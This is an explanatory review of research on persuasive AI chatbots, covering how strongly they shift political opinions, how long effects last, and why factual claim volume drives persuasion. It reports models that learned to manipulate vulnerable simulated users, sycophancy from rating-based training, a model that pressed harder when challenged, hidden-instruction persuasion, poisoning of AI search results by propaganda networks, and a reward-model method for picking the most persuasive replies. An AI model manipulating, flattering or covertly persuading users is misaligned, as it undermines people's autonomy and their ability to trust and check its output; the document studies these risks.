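# Mass misinformation from persuasive AI: the risks and the proposed responses

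## What is persuasive AI, and why might it spread misinformation?

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. The term mostly refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can discuss almost any subject and adapt an argument to each reply. Some organisations use them to persuade people, in advertising or political campaigns, but chatbots also sometimes change a user's mind without anyone intending it. A model can argue for a false claim as fluently as for a true one, so researchers worry that these systems could mislead people on a mass scale.

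### How a language model learns to please

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run hundreds of billions of words or more through it and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Text on that scale includes adverts, speeches and arguments, so the model learns the patterns of persuasive writing. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly.

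The weakness of training models on human ratings is that raters can only reward what they notice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, points out that raters who mean to reward helpfulness may instead reward the appearance of it. Checking whether minimum wages increase inflation, for example, takes far more work than judging whether a paragraph on the subject sounds friendly and confident. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

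Jones and Bergen describe an extreme case of this, a 2024 experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. A few of these users gave high ratings to harmful reassurance, such as being told it was fine to keep taking heroin. The models learned to single out those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total. In the therapy task, the models gave manipulative replies 95% of the time to these vulnerable users and 2% of the time to the rest. Because the users were simulated, the result is evidence that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in products.

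### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. The term is neutral and includes, for example, a doctor convincing a patient to get vaccinated. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

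El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach, who persuades rationally by explaining the proven health benefits of exercise but manipulates by shaming the client's body. A coach may well do both in the same session, and they concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Jones and Bergen raise a harder case, an argument that uses only facts but picks them to suit one side. They doubt that any clear line separates reasoning from manipulation there.

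The distinction still matters because a method can do harm whatever its result. According to the account El-Sayed and colleagues adopt, manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy, even if they exercise more and feel better as a result. Rational persuasion can also end badly, as when someone accepts excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

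Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A trader who makes up the claim that apple seeds cure cancer in order to sell them is spreading disinformation, while a customer who believes the claim and repeats it to a sick friend is spreading misinformation. Manipulation is a method rather than a type of content, and it overlaps only partly with misinformation. For example, a coach can manipulate a client by shaming them, without saying anything false.

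Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have intent. Jones and Bergen avoid this question by defining strategic deception in terms of behaviour. By their definition, a model deceives strategically, rather than making random mistakes, if it can produce true answers but selectively produces misleading ones when instructions or rewards favour them.

### Where AI-made falsehoods come from

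An operator can instruct a model to mislead. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) lists fake news, rumours, conspiracy theories and propaganda among the things a malicious user can request. Models refuse some such requests, but people have found many ways around them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the instruction matters in an experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, most often an appeal to fear, an attack on some other group or an appeal to guilt. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, the share was 8.8%. These figures count manipulative tactics, not false statements, so they are more direct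 evidence that the model follows bad instructions than that it lies.

Models also sometimes produce falsehoods that nobody intended, in fluent statements with no basis in fact that researchers call hallucinations. Jones and Bergen think these are probably not the main danger. They cite a study in which professional fact-checkers examined 128 claims that GPT-4 had made in conversation and judged 127 true and one misleading. They also argue that random errors differ from one another and so are unlikely to give a whole society the same misconception. That argument seems right for wrong dates or invented references, but weaker for flattery, which pushes users further towards what they already think. If many users share a mistake, flattery will reinforce it in all of them.

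A model can be persuasive even when it is wrong. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI-generated analysis, the model made further appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a human to check the output, because checking led to more persuasion.

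Finally, a model may repeat a falsehood planted online. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a propagandist can publish pages for them to find. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions, for a network of reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable.

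Researchers disagree about whether this works. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, summarises tests by the British think tank Demos on material from one Russian influence operation (a coordinated campaign to sway opinion, usually while hiding who runs it). Of 3,000 responses from five models, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, find by contrast that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and that when the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to studies that used small sets of questions.

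Both findings could be true. Demos concentrated on the output of a single operation, while Greene and Shapiro also asked general questions about Ukraine, a topic with plenty of honest sources, and found even less propaganda in the answers. Results also depend on the product. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that, in a test NPR ran with the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

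### Four conditions for mass harm

For AI to deceive people on a mass scale, it must be persuasive, people must believe its falsehoods, those falsehoods must reach many people, and the effects must last or spread.

A hypothetical example shows why reach, duration and accuracy each matter. Suppose a country has ten million voters, and a chatbot shifts the opinion of everyone who discusses an election with it by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If a thousand voters use it, the average shift across the electorate is a thousandth of a point. If a million do, the average shift is one point, but that falls to a tenth of a point if nine-tenths of the effect fades by polling day. And if the chatbot persuades only when its claims are accurate, it changes voters' opinions without misinforming them.

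The conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a small effect on a very large audience might decide a close vote, and a shift in opinion that fades within a week lasts long enough if the vote is the next day.

There are serious reasons to doubt that all four will hold. Jones and Bergen note that advertisers and campaigners have long refined persuasion, so AI may add little to the best human messages, and that AI arguments on opposite sides may cancel out. They also describe an old disagreement between researchers who think people are credulous and easy to exploit through their biases, and others who think people are canny and careless mainly about beliefs that have little effect on them. If the latter are right, better rhetoric may do little to spread falsehoods and could even help the truth by prompting people to think. However,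 a political belief can have little effect on the person who holds it, while the votes that follow from it affect everyone.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and the rest to a control group that does not talk with it. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between the two groups, in points on the scale.

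In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close the old bridge to cars" before and after talking to a chatbot. Half discuss the bridge with it, and the other half, the control group, chat with it about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 48. The bridge group finishes at 60 and the control group at 50. The control group rises 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it. The persuasive effect is therefore the bridge group's 12-point rise minus those 2 points, or 10 points.

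This figure is an average, so all hundred people might have moved by ten points, or twenty might have moved by fifty points while eighty did not move at all. It does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds, because someone who goes from 70 to 80, for example, supported the closure from the start. The figure also doesn't show whether the chatbot told the truth, whether the change will last beyond that afternoon, or whether these people would ever have discussed the bridge with a chatbot if nobody had recruited them.

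The meaning of a persuasion study's result depends on its control group. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read one-sided information cards, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to reading. This is a harder test than comparing the chatbot with a chat about an unrelated topic such as cooking. They also counted how many people strengthened or reversed their opinion, where many studies report an average shift in points, and they asked people to act as well as give their opinions. On public policy, the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to promise to sign a petition, but it made no significant difference to donations. Telling the model to manipulate people on policy made it use manipulative tactics more than three times as often but gave it no significant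 advantage, so the number of tactics seems to be a poor predictor of who will change their mind.

### How the concern developed

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) was an early warning about persuasive AI, published a few months after ChatGPT's release. Burtell and Woodside defined AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately left out intent. One of their examples was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant it to suggest this. Their larger fear was that a system talking to millions of people individually could shift mass opinion faster than ideas travel from person to person. They also gave reasons why AI might persuade poorly, including its lack of a body and first-hand experience, and people's distrust of new technology. They considered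 bans, labels for AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and thought none of them foolproof.

In 2023, Chen and Shu reported evidence that AI-written misinformation is harder for both people and detection software to spot than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. They called for technologists, sociologists, psychologists, educators and policymakers to work on the problem together. By the end of 2024, Jones and Bergen had dozens of experiments on AI persuasion to review. The updated version of their survey, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), reports that models are roughly as persuasive as untrained people. That estimate may already be too low, since Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models outperformed political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

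Psychologists run experiments on persuasion and explain the weaknesses that make people susceptible to it, while linguists examine the wording itself. *Manipulation, Influence and Deception*, a collection of research on persuasive language, covers both small features of wording and the ways speakers establish credibility and expertise. In Cambridge University Press' *Decoding Persuasion* (2025), the collection's editors illustrate the difference between the two fields with a dating guide full of special jargon. A linguist would ask what the jargon means and how it persuades, and a psychologist would try to measure whether the tricks succeed and on whom.

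The distinction between the method of influence and its result matters when policymakers decide which kinds of influence to forbid and who must prevent them. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release can observe the methods it uses to persuade, but any harm would come later, to people the developer will never meet.

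## How strongly can a chatbot change people's minds?

One conversation with a recent chatbot moves people's political opinions by roughly 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the subject and the country. On policy questions, chatbots shift opinions more than expert human persuaders who also have to type. Most of the shift disappears within months. These recent results replaced earlier findings that AI and humans were about equally persuasive.

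### Why early studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments up to May 2025 that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Only seven studies met its criteria, with a total of 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons.

The meta-analysis converted each result to Hedges' g so that it could combine studies that used different scales. Hedges' g is the difference between the average results for AI and humans, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers), with a slight correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would put AI ahead by half a point. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.05 to 0.09, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either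 AI or humans.

The tie is an average of 12 results that varied, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. In seven, the AI wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. Two asked participants how effective a message seemed, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed their minds.

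When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the format and the topic together, conversations were more persuasive than single messages by about half a standard deviation. That fits later results, but it is weak evidence by itself, because an analysis with five variables and only 12 data points can fit almost any pattern. The same analysis also made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

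### What a conversation adds to a message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In one comparison, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, while others discussed the issue with the same model. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. This works out to a shift of about 7 points from the message and about 10 from the conversation.

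Conversations with a chatbot were more persuasive than a 200-word text, but the text had about two-thirds of the effect. The difference may come from the amount of argument rather than the back-and-forth. Conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about one, so the people who talked saw far more argument. Experiments would need to compare conversations with texts of the same length to show whether the back-and-forth matters.

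By contrast, the American studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages that drew people into an interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight, because their much larger samples made them better able to detect a difference of three points.

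In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points across all the conditions they tested. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. The last figure is higher partly because people who start lower on the scale can move further up it. Someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points, while someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10.

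### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated British policy proposals before and after a conversation. A website paired each participant at random with a human or an AI model, without telling them which, and the two exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The researchers used six models in all, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

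AI moved people by about 13 points. The table gives the results for the humans.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, picking those they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The top performers in all three groups could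 win up to £1,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, because an average can hide a few very persuasive people. The best human score, from one of the debaters, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

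Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, to learn from the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They changed their style and used 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it.

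After only eight hours of coaching, the debaters scored 9.7 points, the highest of any human group. They might have gained more with months of practice. The gap between them and the AI closed when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person.

That result points to the main limit of the comparison, which is that typing favors the chatbot. Canvassers usually work by voice, where they can use tone, timing and the other person's face, and where a chatbot loses the advantage of writing 300 words in a second. The website also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI-written text out of their conversations but slowed them down. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better. The experiments do establish that AI is now the stronger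 persuader in written conversation between strangers, which includes a good deal of modern campaigning and most online argument.

### Views of election candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have rarely considered. Lin and colleagues tested this before three national elections, in experiments published in Nature in December 2025. They randomly assigned people to chat with a model that supported one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

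The effects differed a lot by country. In the United States, with about 2,300 participants, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

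David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, that the American result was "not a huge effect". It was still about four times the effect of political adverts that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Rand also said, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland named a different choice after the conversation when asked how they would vote that day. These were stated intentions, given minutes after hearing only one side's argument, so the figure is probably close to the largest effect that a single conversation could have on votes.

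Americans may have moved so much less than Canadians because almost all of them already had a settled opinion of Trump. Timing can't explain the difference, because the Canadian experiment took place in the final week of the campaign, when people had had the most time to decide, while the American one took place about two months before the vote. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts supports the idea that settled opinions are harder to change. About 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject most voters had probably thought about much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effects there reached double digits. According to Scientific American, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. If this pattern holds generally, chatbots will have more influence on obscure ballot measures and little-known local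 candidates than on the most prominent contests.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Comparing a chatbot with adverts from earlier elections is risky because the people and circumstances were different. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both in the same survey. In August 2025 they assigned some of their 12,988 American participants to discuss an immigration policy with a chatbot, and others to watch either a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds or an unrelated one. The policy would let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

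The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a video. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier study.

These numbers look bigger than those of the other experiments partly because they measure something different, the share of people who move into support. Someone who goes from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counts as a full convert, although the same person might have moved only 15 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot also had much more time than the video, which lasted a minute at most, and its side of a typical conversation came to 614 words. The video may well have been more persuasive per minute, and it is easier to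 get someone to watch a video than to argue with a machine.

The same researchers had earlier run an almost identical test with an older Claude model and found no significant difference between the chatbot and the adverts. That test was one of the seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled. With nearly the same method, newer models were more persuasive than the adverts. This suggests that the models had improved, and that single messages and weak measures do not fully explain why the early research found no significant difference.

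In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four of the newest models at the time on 6,157 people, with each model arguing against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7% of people, GPT-5 of 15.6%, Gemini 3 of 14.7% and Grok 4 of 11.8%. Claude also came first and Grok last on most measures in the August experiment. The order of the top three is uncertain because the differences between them are small compared with the margins of error, but Grok's lower score is fairly consistent. All four models had larger effects when arguing for the liberal side. The researchers can't tell whether the models argue that side better or whether the conservatives in their sample were easier to persuade.

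Chen and colleagues found only one case in thousands of conversations in which a model refused to argue the side it had been given, so refusals did not limit how persuasive the models were.

### From opinions to money

People can change their answer on a rating scale without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

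Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Slightly more people donated after talking to the AI, but most of its lead came from donors who gave a larger share of the pound.

The donations were only pennies. Participants had received the money moments before and may not have thought of it as theirs, and giving away 20 pence is a much smaller commitment than signing up for a monthly payment. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour "low-stakes" and say that the result may not hold for votes or large donations. The low stakes are less of a problem for the comparison with the canvassers, because the chatbot and the canvassers were asking for the same small sums.

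Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot with one-sided information cards and found that the chatbot made no significant difference to donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and another team found sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most action. A chatbot that moves opinion by 10 points may therefore move behaviour by much more or much less, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

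### How much is left after months

Three studies included a later follow-up with participants. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. According to Vargiu and Nai, Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month.

In the longest follow-up, which comes from the 2026 experiments, 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies rated them again in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was 1.5 points below the effect of AI and too small to distinguish from zero.

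About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave its participants a new £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on what people gave this time. A small effect could still exist, since the confidence interval for the difference between AI and canvassers ran from 2 pence in the canvassers' favour to 5 pence in the AI's. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, unlike the main experiments, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it.

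Persuasion appears to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. In the follow-up, about 15% remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it is consistent with the idea that some people stay persuaded, or that some parts of what they heard have a lasting effect.

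Participants in any persuasion experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and adjust their answers to be polite. Politeness can explain a higher rating a minute after the conversation, but it is a poor explanation for the 1.9 points that remained ten months later.

A single conversation with a chatbot in the winter before a vote would have perhaps a seventh of its original effect left by polling day. By then, the person will also have heard from many other people.

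### Would repeated conversations add up?

The experiments above mostly measured the effect of one conversation on one subject, but most people who use chatbots use them more than once. The effect of repeated conversations depends on whether each one works as well as the first. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of any shift survives each month. The second conversation would take them to 14 points, the third to 15.6, and the total would level off just below 17. Under these assumptions, repetition does much more to keep the effect from fading than to increase it.

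The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Someone who has already heard the best arguments may be persuaded less the second time, or may start to find the chatbot tiresome. But hearing an argument again could also help the change in opinion last, so that more than 40% of it remains.

The best test so far found that the effects of chatbot persuasion accumulated very little over time, although it tested hidden rather than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot hidden instructions to push people away from their existing views on universal basic income over eight weeks. Compared with a control group, these people moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and the weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing. A single conversation with open persuasion moved people about ten times as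 far. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the hidden persuasion would move people less than 1 point and the open conversation 8 or 9.

This result is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into everyday help, at least over two months and on one subject. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that argues its case openly every week. The eight-week figure also averages over everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, however much they used it, so the effect on heavy users could be larger.

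## What makes AI-written arguments persuasive?

Chatbots seem to change political opinions mainly by making many factual claims in a short time. How many they make depends on their training and instructions, which matter more than the size of the model or the information it has about the person. The methods that make a chatbot more persuasive usually make it less accurate. Linguists have found other features of AI-written text that could persuade people, such as appeals to experts and words of certainty, but there is much less evidence that these change opinions.

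### Model size and post-training

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of computing power, the largest with more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. On average, each tenfold increase added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. The gain was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, computing power made no reliable difference.

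Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, though the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so they can't tell which part of the training made the newer version more persuasive, or whether the company intended it.

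### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, in two ways. In one, they trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. These models became more accurate but hardly more persuasive, with a gain of 0.3 points that could easily be chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers trained this model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 past conversations and their effects on people's opinions, so that it could predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would be. Each time a new participant wrote a message, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, depending on the experiment. The reward model scored every draft, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

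Suppose a chatbot is arguing that a city should close an old bridge to cars. It drafts three messages, which are a description of a cyclist's accident, a list of accident figures, and a question about what worries the person. If the reward model predicts that the person's agreement will be 63 out of 100 after reading the figures, and 58 and 55 after the other drafts, the chatbot sends the figures.

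This method made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can match massive proprietary ones. That slightly overstates what the small model can do, because a version of GPT-4o chose its replies. Anyone copying the method would need a reward model of similar quality and thousands of conversations, with a record of how much each one changed someone's view. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the research, doesn't allow the team to share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

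For proprietary models, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write similar drafts, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. They also think a better version of the method could achieve more, because all the drafts in their experiments followed the same instructions. Different instructions would give the reward model more varied drafts, such as a story and a list of facts.

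### Facts, stories and personal details

Instructions alone made a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The simplest was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, show that other people agreed, or draw out the person's views at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The most effective prompt was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest prompt and about a point less than 10.6 for the next best.

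Prompting the chatbot to use moral appeals or deep canvassing made it less persuasive than the simplest prompt did. Deep canvassing has worked for human canvassers on doorsteps, so it may depend on a human listener, or just on more time. In a nine-minute typed conversation, asking questions leaves the chatbot less time for arguments.

Tailoring arguments to personal data, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added little in two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots each person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some experiments also details such as age, gender, education and party. They also trained chatbots on such data. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

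Some evidence suggests that AI-written messages are more persuasive when tailored to the reader. In experiments reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. However, people may rate a message highly because they already agree with it.

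Personal data may add little because a conversation already supplies the most useful details. Someone who complains that closing a bridge would ruin their commute has told the chatbot which objection to answer, and it doesn't need their age or party to do so. People's own accounts fit this explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) asked people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had weakened after talking to an AI what had persuaded them. The 584 people whose answers it analysed overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic tailored to them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. However, people don't always know why they changed their minds, and may prefer to think it was the evidence.

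### Counting claims

Because the facts prompt succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other prompts.

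Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in that effect across all the versions and prompts tested, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also argue more clearly or stick closer to the subject.

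If claims do matter, newer models may have an advantage without any special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.0 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. Both figures come from the same persuasion prompt, and the newer test covered a subset of the same issues. But the old and new models weren't tested side by side, so something other than the model could explain part of the difference.

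### Slowing the AI down

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly by making the AI write as slowly and briefly as elite debaters. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers delayed the AI's replies and set a target length. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day to correct for earlier overshooting. The restricted AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

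The slowed AI was also about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points in either direction. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, with both ratings about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

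The slowed AI made roughly one claim every 30 words, compared with one every 50 before. It was less persuasive, so the total number of claims seems to matter more than their density. But it made two-thirds fewer claims and lost less than a third of its persuasive effect, which suggests that the first few claims persuade people more than the later ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between the groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. After accounting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Thirteen groups is a small sample for this kind of analysis, but the pattern held both among the humans and among the AI models.

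The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, so they must have ended up making four or five. Yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12. They may have chosen better claims, or people may give more weight to a claim when there are fewer others around it. Either way, skill still seems to matter when the AI can't rely on volume. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

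Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. Alternatively, most claims might do nothing, and a longer list might make it more likely that one of them suits the person. In that case, a chatbot that could guess the right argument would need only one. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, so even weak claims would help.

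Claims about an issue are much less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the types of conversation that people felt they learned more from changed their opinions more, but didn't make them more likely to act. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. In the 2026 fundraising experiment, the AI instead gave facts about what a donation would achieve, so some kinds of information may be better than others at getting people to act.

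### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the chatbots said in the 2025 experiments was true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages, all of which came from one model.

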